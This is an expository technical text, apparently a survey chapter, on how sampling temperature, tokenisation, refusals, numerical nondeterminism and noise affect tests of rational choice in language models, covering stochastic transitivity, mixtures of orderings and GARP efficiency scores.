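Budget experiments usually ask for an amount, such as 47 points out of 100. Some models have a single token for each number of up to three digits, but others write one digit at a time. For these models, the probability of 47 is the probability of "4" times the probability of "7" after "4".

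Someone dividing 100 points should hardly care whether one good gets 49 or 50, and the logit choice rule would make the two answers about equally likely. A language model that generates one digit at a time can give them very different probabilities. Suppose its first digit is "4" 55% of the time and "5" 45% of the time. After "4" it picks the second digit almost evenly, and after "5" it picks "0" nine times out of ten. It will then answer 50 in about 40% of runs and 49 in about 5%.

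At temperature 0, the same model starts with "4", the more likely first digit, and can no longer reach 50. Its answer is a number in the forties that would come up in about one run in 18 at temperature 1. So temperature 0 doesn't always produce the model's most common answer, and the same can happen with chains of reasoning.

Even a one-letter answer can depart from the simple formula if the vocabulary contains several versions of the letter, for example with and without a space in front. Buchanan and Foster add up the probabilities of the versions, which gives the label a combined score of

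$$T\log\sum_r e^{u_r/T}$$

where u_r is the score of version r. This score depends on the temperature. If "A" has two versions that each score 2 and "B" has one that scores 2.5, the model answers "A" 55% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 42% at 0.5.

### Refusals and other invalid answers

Experimenters often discard answers that aren't on the menu. For one-token answers, this doesn't change the odds between A and B. An off-menu token isn't necessarily a sign of reluctance. Buchanan and Foster point out that some models have learned to format their output and may start with an asterisk.

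Discarding refusals can mislead when a model reasons before answering, since some lines of reasoning may end in refusal more often than others. Suppose half of a model's lines of reasoning favour a risky investment and half a safe one, and the model refuses to answer after 40% of the first kind and 10% of the second. Out of 100 replies, 30 choose the risky investment and 45 the safe one. The risky investment therefore makes up 40% of the valid answers, although half of the reasoning favoured it. Reporting refusals as a separate outcome at least makes the problem visible.

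Automatic retries can make the problem worse by mixing two language models' choices in one data set. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes an optional setting that sends requests declined by Fable's safety classifiers to another model.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but the same prompt can still get different answers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that the output can depend on whether the server processes the prompt alone or in a batch with others.

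The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if we add from left to right, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, but to 101 if we add the two small numbers first.

Servers combine requests from many users into batches to save time. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that chips organise their additions differently for different batch sizes, so a model's scores for the same prompt can vary slightly with how busy the server is. *The Token Not Taken* cites work by He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, who argue that the calculation is often perfectly repeatable for a given batch. Users see variation because they don't control which batch their request joins.

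Numerical nondeterminism changes token probabilities only slightly. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the effect in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters working on maths and coding problems. The probability of the top token had an average standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points in the 16-bit number format BF16, and below 0.1 percentage points in FP16, which keeps more significant digits.

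For a one-token choice, shifts of this size change the answer only if two options are nearly tied. Long answers have more tokens that could change, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that all the text after a single changed word can diverge. If each token had a 1-in-1,000 chance of changing, a 2,000-token answer would change at least once in 86% of repeats. The real rate is uncertain, but *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) found that divergences were sparse in thousands of fixed-seed completions from OpenAI's service and concentrated at a small number of token positions.

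*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats the problem as a shift in token probabilities, which can affect answers at any temperature. In most choice experiments above temperature 0, this shift should be negligible next to sampling error, which was about 4.5 percentage points even with Foster's 480 replies per question. At temperature 0, it is the main source of variation left, and customers of a commercial service can't control it. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed affects only the draw. Researchers who run open-weight models themselves can keep the hardware and the batches the same.

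### Which models still accept a temperature setting

Callers can no longer choose the temperature for several leading commercial models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities unless they turn reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can answer without reasoning. In OpenAI's current range, callers can therefore set the temperature only when reasoning is off, where the one-token model might apply.

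Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Fable 5.2, which always reasons. Developers can turn off reasoning in Claude Opus 5 except at the two highest effort levels, but Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature even when reasoning is off. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page lists the permitted values for that earlier model as a temperature of 1 and a top-p of at least 0.99, or no setting at all.

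Sample code in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets the temperature to 0 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the developer Vincent Schmalbach, citing Google's migration guide, reports on his blog that the setting has no effect on Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Moonshot AI fixes the temperature for Kimi K2.6 on its own service and fixes top-p at 0.95, so callers there can't avoid the truncation problem.

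A service that ignores a setting is more likely to mislead an experimenter than one that rejects it. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that the service ignores temperature for that model. An experimenter who tried several temperatures through OpenRouter would get much the same answers at each and might conclude that temperature has no effect on the model's choices.

When the temperature is fixed, experimenters can vary the options instead, because under the logit choice rule, doubling the utility gap has the same effect as halving the temperature. They can offer a lottery against a series of rising sure amounts to find where the agent is indifferent and how sharply its choices change around that point. Tak and colleagues fitted a curve to Qwen3-4B's choices with reasoning on, and the choices switched abruptly near the point where the two options had equal expected value.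 Changing the reasoning effort is not a good substitute for changing the temperature, because it alters the reasoning itself.

### Whether random utility applies at temperature 0

Reusens and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro 240 pairs of hotel rooms that differed in price, view and five other attributes. They fitted a logit model to the answers to estimate how much each model would pay for each attribute. They excluded the GPT-5 family because those models don't support temperature 0. Fitting a logit model to answers given at temperature 0 looks like a mistake if sampling is the source of the noise, because in Buchanan and Foster's model the noise vanishes as the temperature approaches 0.

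Reusens and colleagues argue that the noise in their model stands for unobserved variation between dilemmas, so it doesn't require different answers to the same dilemma. Economists often interpret random utility this way for people: shoppers may know exactly what they want, but the economist doesn't see everything that matters to them. In terms of token scores, the gap between the two answers to question q is

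$$\Delta u_q=\kappa\,\Delta V_q+\eta_q$$

where ΔV is the difference in fitted utility, κ is the scale and η is whatever the fitted utility leaves out. At temperature 0, the model chooses A whenever the sum is positive. Since η differs from question to question, the share of A answers still rises gradually with ΔV. Buchanan and Foster find the same kind of residual when they fit token scores directly, but they treat it as error in their utility function.

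The disagreement affects what a fitted probability means. If the logit model gives A a probability of 70% at temperature 0, we should expect the language model to choose A in about 70% of questions with that utility gap. Repeating any one of those questions adds almost no information, because η is persistent noise and, rounding aside, the answer will be the same every time.

Estimates of willingness to pay can still be valid despite this, because they are ratios in which the size of the noise cancels, provided η is unrelated to the attributes. Reusens and colleagues also ran the dilemmas ten times at a temperature of 0.7 and got similar estimates. That is reassuring about the estimates, but it doesn't show where the noise comes from, because both accounts predict this similarity.

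The method fails when the fitted utility explains every choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose the cheaper room when told that the user was a student travelling on a tight budget. A larger price coefficient always fits such data better, so no finite value fits best, and Reusens and colleagues could not estimate the model.

Noise between questions also doesn't include the effect of anything that all the questions share. Every prompt described the hotel club's breakfast and evening cocktails. When Reusens and colleagues cut that description, Llama's estimated willingness to pay for club access fell from 1,874 to 864 Hong Kong dollars. The description had been the same in all 240 dilemmas, so its effect had been part of the logit model's estimate of Llama's taste for the club.

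## Testing repeated choices for a single ordering, several orderings or none

No ordering is consistent with a cycle of choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. But when each choice is a random draw, an agent with one fixed ordering will sometimes produce a cycle by chance. To test whether a language model has one ordering, several or none, an experimenter has to estimate its choice probabilities and compare them with those each kind of agent could produce.

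### How often a fixed ranking produces cycles

Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the agent follows the logit choice rule, and the experimenter asks about each pair once. At a temperature of 1, the agent chooses A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. The chance of getting A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or about 6.4%. The chance of the opposite cycle, B over A, C over B and A over C, is 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.88, which is also about 6.4%. About 13% of runs therefore contain a cycle.

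| Temperature | A over B, and B over C | A over C | Runs with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 98% | 3% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 13% |
| 2 | 62% | 73% | 21% |
| Very high | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The agent's ordering is the same in every row.

Under the logit choice rule, the two directions of a cycle are equally likely whatever the utilities are, a result that He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, credit to Luce. So if a model keeps cycling in one direction more often than the other, it isn't following that rule.

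An agent that flips a coin for every pair is more likely to produce a cycle when there are more options. Seven options make 21 pairs, and Wasson and colleagues count 2,097,152 possible records with one choice per pair. Only 5,040 of these, or 0.24%, contain no cycle, so with seven options the agent will almost always produce at least one.

Some noisy agents cycle more often than a coin-flipper does. In *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, Rubinstein and Segal (2012) studied an agent that treats each option as a lottery. At every comparison, the agent draws a new, independent value for each of the two options and picks the option with the higher value. They proved that such an agent cycles in at most 8/27 of runs, or about 30%. It reaches this limit when, for example, A is always worth 2, B is worth 4 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, and C is worth 3 two-thirds of the time and 0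 otherwise. The agent then chooses A over B with probability 2/3, B over C with probability 5/9, and C over A with probability 2/3.

This agent's most likely choices form a cycle, yet 70% of its single-draw runs are transitive. Rubinstein and Segal conclude that a record with few cycles doesn't show that someone has a stable ranking and makes occasional mistakes.

### What each kind of agent can produce

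Write p(A,B) for the probability that the agent chooses A from the pair A and B. Suppose p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least one half. Three conditions then set a lower limit for p(A,C):

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least one half.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the smaller of p(A,B) and p(B,C).
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the larger of the two.

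If the first two probabilities are 60% and 80%, the limits are 50%, 60% and 80%.

An agent satisfies the strong condition if it has fixed utilities and adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option. Its choice probabilities then depend only on the gap in utility between the two options, and the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. The logit choice rule is one such model.

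The argument fails if some options are noisier than others. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted a model with independent normal noise in which every option has its own mean μ and its own standard deviation σ:

$$p(A,B)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. Suppose the means of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the standard deviations are 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The agent chooses A over B 92% of the time and B over C 63% of the time, but A over C only 74% of the time, because C is so noisy. Strong transitivity would require at least 92%. The agent still has a single ordering, by mean utility, and its choices satisfy the moderate condition. He and Natenzon prove that this condition holds exactly when choice probabilities depend on the utility gap divided by some measure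 of distance between the two options. For normal noise, this distance is the square root in the formula.

People often violate strong transitivity. In one experiment that He and Natenzon describe, prison inmates in Michigan had to pick the larger of two rectangles. They picked a slightly larger rectangle 85% of the time when the other one had a similar shape, but 67% of the time when the shapes differed more. When they chose between the two smaller rectangles, which had equal areas, they picked each half the time. These results are no reason to think the inmates had several rankings of the rectangles, so a violation of strong transitivity is weak evidence against a single ordering.

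A mixture of orderings has to meet a different condition. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. The chance of drawing a ranking that does both of the first two things is at least p(A,B) + p(B,C) − 1, so p(A,C) can't be lower than that:

$$p(A,B)+p(B,C)-p(A,C)\le 1$$

This triangle inequality must hold for every three options, taken in every order. With up to five options, any choice probabilities that satisfy it could have come from a mixture of orderings. With six or more options, the probabilities must also meet further conditions.

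Suppose an agent draws one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, with equal chances, before every choice. Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C and two put C above A, so the agent makes each of these choices two-thirds of the time. Weak transitivity therefore fails, and taking the majority of many answers would produce a cycle every time. But the triangle inequality holds, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1. When each pair is asked only once, the agent cycles in a third of runs, and Rubinstein and Segal prove that no mixture of rankings can cycle more often.

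Choices can also satisfy weak transitivity but violate the triangle inequality. Wasson and colleagues give the example of an agent that always chooses A over B and B over C but splits evenly between A and C. Here 1 + 1 − 1/2 is 1.5, which exceeds the inequality's limit of 1, so no mixture of rankings could produce these choices.

| Kind of agent | Condition on its choice probabilities | Highest cycle rate in single draws |
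|---|---|---|
| Fixed utilities, same noise for every option | Strong transitivity | 1/4 |
| Fixed utilities, normal noise that differs between options | Moderate transitivity | 1/4 |
| Independent random utilities of any shape | Triangle inequality | 8/27 |
| Mixture of orderings | Triangle inequality | 1/3 |
| One ordering, followed at least half the time on every pair | Weak transitivity | 1/2 |

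These descriptions overlap. An agent that follows the logit choice rule is also a mixture of orderings, because each set of noise draws ranks the options. Moderate transitivity implies the triangle inequality, so with up to five options a mixture can reproduce the pairwise choices of any moderately transitive agent. To show that a model has several orderings, an experimenter needs choices that a mixture could explain but no single noisy ordering could.

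The limits of 1/4 in the table follow from the formula for the chance of a cycle. With p, q and r for the probabilities of A over B, B over C and A over C, the chance is

$$pq(1-r)+(1-p)(1-q)r$$

When p and q are both at least one half, this chance never rises as r increases. Moderate transitivity requires r to be at least the smaller of p and q. If q is the smaller, the chance is therefore at most q(1 − q), which never exceeds 1/4. If r is below one half, weak transitivity fails and the chance is at least 1/4.

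Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot, and estimated how often the choices among three outcomes would form a cycle. The rate was lower in more capable models and below 1% in the largest. A set of three outcomes that violates weak transitivity produces a cycle at least a quarter of the time, so fewer than 4% of the sets can have violated it in the largest models.

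The trend across models is harder to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues regard it as a sign of growing coherence, but they also found that the larger models chose more decisively, which alone would lower the cycle rate. In the example with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, reducing the temperature from 1 to 0.38 lowers the rate from 13% to below 1% without changing the ordering.

### Ten Llama models choosing between gambles

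Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, ran an early test of weak transitivity and the mixture condition. They used five sets of five gambles from experiments on people. In each set, a larger prize came with a smaller chance of winning, for example 5.00 dollars with a chance of 7/24 against 4.75 dollars with a chance of 8/24. Ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 chose from every pair in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, which made 60,000 choices. Pooling the two orders gave 20 answers per pair for each model and format. (The appendix lists one seed twice, so two of the ten runs may have been identical.)

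For every combination of model, gamble set and format, Song and colleagues calculated one Bayes factor for weak transitivity and one for a mixture of orderings, 600 in all. Each Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a hypothesis that restricts the choice probabilities with how well they fit one that allows any probabilities. Only 11 of the 600 gave substantial evidence against the restriction, ten against the mixture and one against weak transitivity.

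All 11 came from chat or instruct models, which are further trained to act as assistants, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred in the only format that combined percentages with a dollar sign, so rewording the same gambles could affect the result.

A mixture of orderings was the best description in most cases, but a model that ignored the gambles could produce the same result. For example, a model that always picks the first gamble has choice probabilities of one half in the pooled data, which is well inside the region that mixtures allow. For five options, that region covers only 5% of all possible combinations of choice probabilities, so data inside it can give a Bayes factor of up to 20 in favor of a mixture.

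The region for weak transitivity covers 12% of the space of possible choice probabilities. But when every true probability is one half, sampling error moves the estimates in and out of that region, and the Bayes factor stays near 1. Song and colleagues found that results from base models, which have had no assistant training, favoured the mixture of orderings most consistently. Position bias might explain this result equally well.

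### Seven models and sets of fifty items

Chawla and colleagues tested seven models on four tasks, each with 50 items compared in 1,225 pairs. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the US city with more people, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should sacrifice. The last task came from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on human judgments about self-driving cars.

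Chawla and colleagues ordered the items by average win rate. For every three items, they measured how far the probability of choosing the highest over the lowest fell short of what strong transitivity requires. Even a consistent agent would show some shortfall from sampling error, so they compared the real shortfall with that in 1,000 simulated data sets, where the choice probability depended only on the difference in average win rate. The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly all cases. This also held within each combination of wording and presentation order.

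The typical excess varied widely across these combinations. It was 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations and 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. The smallest excesses may not mean much, because the simulation uses gaps in average win rate to approximate gaps in utility.

Chawla and colleagues say that all random utility models satisfy strong transitivity, and conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices, however noisy it is. The first claim is true under their definition, which requires independent and identically distributed noise. Economists use the term more broadly to include mixtures of orderings, which needn't satisfy even weak transitivity. Chawla and colleagues also say that the model fitted by Mazeika and colleagues satisfies strong transitivity, but its noise varies between items, so it is guaranteed to satisfy only moderate transitivity.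 The test therefore rules out a single ordering with equal noise for all items, but not one that is noisier for some items than for others.

One of their examples would also rule out unequal noise as an explanation, because it violates weak transitivity. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. Each task has 19,600 sets of three, though, so a count of such violations would be more informative than an example.

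The labels in the prompts are another possible cause. The items appeared under random letters so that a preference for a letter would not matter. According to the published algorithm, however, the software drew two letters once for each pair and used them in all of that pair's prompts. If a model preferred one of the letters, it would choose the item with that letter more often in every repetition, under every wording and in both orders. This persistent noise attached to a pair can violate strong transitivity even if the model has only one ordering. Foster's experiment showed that letter biases can be large. Chawla and colleagues suggest a separate check for label effects but did not run one.

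Their second piece of evidence comes from fitting mixtures. In their mixture model, the agent first draws one of up to five components, with probability π for each. Within component k it chooses item i over item j with probability

$$p_k(i,j)=\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+\frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}$$

The θs are the items' scores in that component, and α is the share of its choices that are random, with both options equally likely. Chawla and colleagues summarise a fit by its effective number of components, in which rare components count for less. Human answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas, for example, split into three components with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives an effective number of 2.57. Choices in the largest component protected children and pregnant women, and those in the next largest protected doctors and executives.

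Gemma 4 31B had a single component on the same dilemmas, similar to the largest human component. DeepSeek-R1 14B's effective number of components was 4.89. The method allows no more than five, so this may only mean that a few orderings didn't describe the choices well.

A component does not necessarily represent a set of values. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two components and 41st in the dominant one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. Some components may also reflect the prompts, because the fits pool all four wordings and both orders. Two of the four wordings for jokes asked the model to be a comedian. If it ranks jokes differently in that role, the pooled data will contain two orderings, even though a user who always writes the same prompt would see only one.

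In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit found only one component even though the strong-transitivity test had rejected a single ordering with equal noise. A second ordering doesn't explain the violations in those cases, but unequal noise or letter bias might.

Predictions on new pairs provide better evidence for several orderings. Chawla and colleagues fitted the models to four-fifths of the pairs and predicted choices on the rest. The mixture predicted better than a single ordering on half-lives and the Moral Machine. Letter bias can't explain this, because the software drew new letters for each pair. On jokes and city populations the gain was small or absent, yet some fits for those tasks had effective numbers of components above 3 and even above 4, so the number of components in a fit is not a reliable sign of several orderings.

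### Ranking moral violations

Wasson and colleagues tested five models on violations of seven moral principles, such as a man blocking his wife from leaving home (liberty) and a woman spray-painting the steps of a courthouse (authority). Each model compared all 21 pairs at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders, which gave 60 choice sets. The choice probabilities came from token scores, so they had no sampling error. In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices satisfied weak transitivity and therefore fitted one ordering. The model followed that ordering decisively, with a probability of at least 90% on every pair, in only eight sets.

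If every pattern of choices were equally likely, only 0.24% of sets would fit an ordering, so 36 of 60 is far more than chance would produce. The requirement for decisiveness is strict, because a set fails it if even one pair of violations is almost equally bad. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting an ordering and six doing so decisively. DeepSeek V3.2 fitted an ordering in nine sets but never decisively.

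Only 13 of the 60 sets were consistent with a mixture of orderings. Wasson and colleagues infer that when a model's choices are transitive, a single ranking usually describes them better than several do. But the two tests allow very different amounts of error. For example, a model that chooses A over B 99% of the time, B over C 99% of the time and A over C 97% of the time clearly follows one ordering. However, 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.97 is 1.01, so it fails the mixture condition by one percentage point. Since the logit choice rule is a special case of a mixture, the other 47 sets don't fit that rule exactly either, whether or not they show a stable ranking.

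Some of the 24 failures of weak transitivity may be due to position bias. Suppose A, B and C score 1, 0.5 and 0 on content, and position bias lowers the score of whichever option comes first by 0.7. If A comes before B and C, and B comes before C, the gap between A and B is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so the model is more likely to choose B. In the same way, it is more likely to choose C over B. The gap between A and C is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so it is more likely to choose A. These choices form a cycle even though the content scores are ordered. If the order of every pair is reversed, the cycle disappears.

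Wasson and colleagues tested the two presentation orders separately, so each result includes any position bias the model had. Reversing the order changed whether the choices fitted a ranking in eight of 30 comparisons, and it changed the ranking or the set of violations in 26 of 30. Averaging the log odds from the two orders before testing, as Buchanan and Foster do, would remove a constant position bias and show how many failures remain.

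Wasson and colleagues leave open whether letting the models reason first would make their choices more transitive.

### Larger menus and graded measures

Choices between two options can't always reveal which orderings an agent draws from. An agent that follows the ordering ABC half the time and CBA the other half will pick each option of every pair 50% of the time. So will an agent that follows ACB or BCA with equal probability, and so will one that flips a coin. Offering all three options at once distinguishes the three agents. The first never picks B, the second never picks C, and the coin-flipper can pick each a third of the time.

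Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, propose a graded measure that can use menus of any size. For a given threshold λ between 0 and 1, an option is acceptable if its choice probability is at least λ times that of the most popular option on the menu. The measure is the share of thresholds for which some ranking explains which options are acceptable on every menu. The ranking may leave some pairs of options uncompared.

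The agent that draws equally from ABC, BCA and CAB chooses the less popular option in every pair half as often as the other. For thresholds up to 0.5, both options are acceptable and the choices do not contradict each other. For higher thresholds, only the more popular option is acceptable, and the three pairs form a cycle. The agent's index on these pairs is 0.5.

An agent that follows the logit choice rule has an index of 1 at any temperature above zero, although its cycle rate in single draws can be between 0 and 25%. Ok and Tserenjigmid contrast this index with an earlier measure, the swap index, which adds up the chances of choosing an option when the menu contains better ones. For the logit agent with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the swap index over the three pairs is 0.66 at a temperature of 1 and 0.26 at 0.5. A lower swap index is meant to indicate more rational choices, so lowering the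 temperature would make the agent seem more rational.

A mixture of orderings can score badly on the new index. The agent that alternates at random between ABC and CBA scores 1 on pairs alone, because every pair is a tie. The index falls to 0 once we include the menu of all three options. B is acceptable against A and against C at every threshold, but the agent never picks it when A and C are both on the menu.

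Ok and Tserenjigmid think this verdict is right for an individual. They compare such an agent to a politician who speaks as a republican or as a socialist depending on a coin toss. In data from two experiments on people, they found that four of 26 subjects violated weak transitivity in a way that a mixture could explain. Chawla and colleagues, by contrast, describe a language model as a parliament of perspectives that are each coherent. Both views can fit the same model behavior, but they differ on whether consistency is a property of the whole agent or of each ranking it draws.

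The index treats ties as fully rational, which is a drawback for language models. If a model always picks the first option, pooling both orders makes every pair a tie, so the model's index on pairs is 1. The index therefore needs to be paired with a measure of whether choices respond to the options at all, such as the scale κ that Buchanan and Foster estimated.

### The McFadden–Richter axiom

The McFadden–Richter axiom applies to any collection of menus and holds exactly when some mixture of orderings could have produced the data. It concerns lists of choices, such as "A from the pair A and B", with repeats allowed. For any such list, the agent's probabilities of making each choice must add up to no more than the largest number of listed choices that a single ordering could produce.

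This is because a mixture's total equals the average number of listed choices that match the drawn ranking, and an average can't exceed the maximum.

For the list "A over B, B over C, C over A", the limit is 2, since no ranking is consistent with all three choices. The agent that draws equally from ABC, BCA and CAB has a total of exactly 2 and passes. An agent that makes each of these choices 70% of the time has a total of 2.1 and fails. Rubinstein and Segal use this three-choice case to prove that mixtures cycle in at most a third of single-draw runs.

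A list can also include choices from menus of different sizes. In the earlier example of top-p sampling, the software always chose A from the pair A and B, but it chose B 4.7% of the time when C was added to the menu. No ranking can place A above B and also place B first among all three, so the limit for these two choices is one. Their probabilities add up to 1.047, which exceeds that limit.

With six or more options, an agent can satisfy moderate transitivity and still fail the axiom, so checking three options at a time can miss the failure. He and Natenzon construct a case in which six choices are certain and three others can have probabilities of 0.51, 0.47 and 0.47. The nine probabilities add up to 7.45, but no ranking is consistent with more than seven of the nine choices.

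The amount by which a total exceeds its limit shows how far the agent is from any mixture of orderings, and approximate versions of the axiom can also put an upper limit on what a trader could gain from the agent. Checking every list is impossible because there are infinitely many. Wasson and colleagues instead had a computer search for weights on all 5,040 rankings of their seven moral principles that would reproduce the 21 choice probabilities. The same search is infeasible for the data of Chawla and colleagues, because the number of possible rankings of 50 items has 65 digits. Their fits with up to five components test a much narrower hypothesis, and a poor fit would not rule out a mixture of more orderings.

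## How sampling noise changes efficiency scores on budget tasks

Raising the sampling temperature makes a language model's answers more random, but in an early experiment on GPT-3.5 it barely lowered the efficiency score (CCEI), which measures how close a set of purchases comes to satisfying GARP. Part of the reason is that most errors on a budget task don't contradict any other answer.

### How an error becomes a violation

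Suppose an agent has 100 to spend on two goods each day, at prices (1, 2) on the first day and (2, 1) on the second. It has equal-share Cobb-Douglas utility, which is half the sum of the logarithms of the two quantities. The agent maximizes its utility at any prices by spending half its money on each good, so it should buy (50, 25) on the first day and (25, 50) on the second.

The agent violates GARP only if it could have afforded each day's bundle on the other day. That requires spending at most a third of its money on good one on the first day and at least two-thirds on the second. It can therefore be wrong by 16 percentage points on both days and still pass. If it gets one day right, no error on the other day can cause a violation. Errors towards the cheaper good, such as spending 80% on good one on the first day, can't cause one either.

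Now let the agent choose between spending 20%, 50% and 80% on good one, following the logit choice rule. The two unequal splits both have a utility 0.223 below that of the equal split, so the agent picks each of them with probability

$$P=\frac{e^{-0.223/T}}{1+2e^{-0.223/T}}$$

The only violation is choosing 20% on the first day and 80% on the second. These choices give the bundles (20, 40) and (40, 20) from the first section, which score 0.8. All other combinations score 1, so the mean score is 1 minus 0.2 times the chance of a violation.

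| Temperature | Equal split | Each unequal split | Chance of a violation | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 9% | 0.8% | 0.998 |
| 1 | 38% | 31% | 9.5% | 0.981 |
| Pure chance | 33% | 33% | 11.1% | 0.978 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the agent makes at least one mistake in 32% of runs, but fewer than 1% of runs contain a violation. At a temperature of 1, its violation rate is so close to that of an agent that ignores its utility that an experimenter would need more than 5,000 runs of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

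### Why small errors cost so little

Small errors that do cause a violation also lower the efficiency score only slightly. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the score as a limit on overspending. An agent scores at least 0.98 if, under some utility function, it could never have saved more than 2% on any budget without losing utility.

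For the Cobb-Douglas agent, we can calculate the possible saving. If it spends a share s on good one, it could have reached the same utility with a fraction

$$2\sqrt{s(1-s)}$$

of its budget. For an equal split this is 1, so there is nothing to save. For a 40% share it is 0.98, and for a 20% share it is 0.8. An agent that always stays within ten percentage points of the equal split therefore scores at least 0.98, however many budgets it faces.

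The logit choice rule also makes errors of this size the most common. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent would choose a 40% share about 82% as often as the equal split and a 20% share only 11% as often, if both were on the menu.

### Why more budgets can only lower the score

An extra answer can create new contradictions but can't remove old ones. We can see this by writing the score as

$$\text{CCEI}=\min\left(1,\ \min_{\text{cycles}}\ \max_{k}\ \frac{p^k\cdot x^{k+1}}{p^k\cdot x^k}\right)$$

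For each link in a cycle of purchases, the fraction is the cost of the next bundle divided by what the agent spent. The link with the largest fraction is the easiest to break. The score is the smallest of these largest fractions across all cycles, so it depends on the cycle that is hardest to break. Adding a budget can only add cycles, so the score can fall or stay the same.

The number of possible contradictions grows quickly with the number of budgets. Two budgets form one pair, 25 form 300 and 50 form 1,225. Repeating the two budgets from the example shows how much the additional pairs affect the mean score.

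| Temperature | Each budget once | Five times | 25 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.838 |
| 1 | 0.981 | 0.859 | 0.800 |
| Pure chance | 0.978 | 0.849 | 0.800 |

The agent in the top row is equally noisy in all three columns. With 50 answers, it has probably made the wrong choice at least once at each set of prices, and one wrong choice at each is enough to lower the score to 0.8. The score can't fall further because the worst options on this menu waste only 20% of the budget. As a result, the longest test no longer separates a temperature of 1 from pure chance. The random agent could score lower on a menu with worse options.

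Two different answers to the same budget question don't contradict each other under GARP, because both bundles cost the same and so neither is strictly preferred. An experimenter who asks one question 100 times and gets 100 different allocations will record a perfect score. The scores in the table fall only because answers at one set of prices contradict answers at the other.

Andrews points out that a score of 1 doesn't always mean that GARP holds. Suppose the agent buys (20, 40) on the first day and 33⅓ of each good on the second. The second bundle would have cost exactly 100 on the first day, and the first bundle would have cost only 80 on the second, so the choices violate GARP. But shrinking the first budget by any amount makes the second bundle unaffordable, so the score is 1. Andrews proves that such ties have zero probability if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous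 range and each answer depends only on its own budget.

### Random choosers as a benchmark

In the two-budget example, an agent with no preferences passes 89% of the time, so the test's power, or its chance of detecting such an agent, is only 11%. In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed measuring power by simulating choosers who pick a random point on every budget line and counting how many violate GARP.

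Choi, Fisman and colleagues used this benchmark for people in *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty* (2007). They asked 93 students and staff at Berkeley to divide money between two risky assets on 50 random budgets by clicking on a line. They also simulated 25,000 random choosers on budgets of the same kind. Every random chooser violated GARP, their mean score was 0.60, and only 12 scored above 0.90. Only nine of the 93 people scored below 0.80. To allow for slips of the mouse, the researchers treated bundles within one token of each other as the same.

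They repeated the simulation with fewer budgets. With ten budgets, 20.2% of random choosers satisfied GARP and 50.6% scored above 0.90. With 25, they report 4.3% and 28.9%. The 28.9% seems too high, because a chooser who scores above 0.90 on 25 independent budgets must also do so on the first ten and on the next ten. The chance of that is 0.506 × 0.506, or 25.6%, so the share for 25 budgets can't be larger. Chen and colleagues used 25 budgets from a similar range in their study of GPT-3.5, and 99.9% of their random choosers violated GARP.

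A noisy agent can still beat a random chooser, so the benchmark for measuring noise should be an agent that maximises utility with errors. Choi, Fisman and colleagues simulated such agents in *Revealing Preferences Graphically*, a companion paper from the same year. Each agent had a fixed utility function and followed the logit choice rule on 50 budgets. The researchers varied its precision, the reciprocal of the temperature, from 1/4 to 10.

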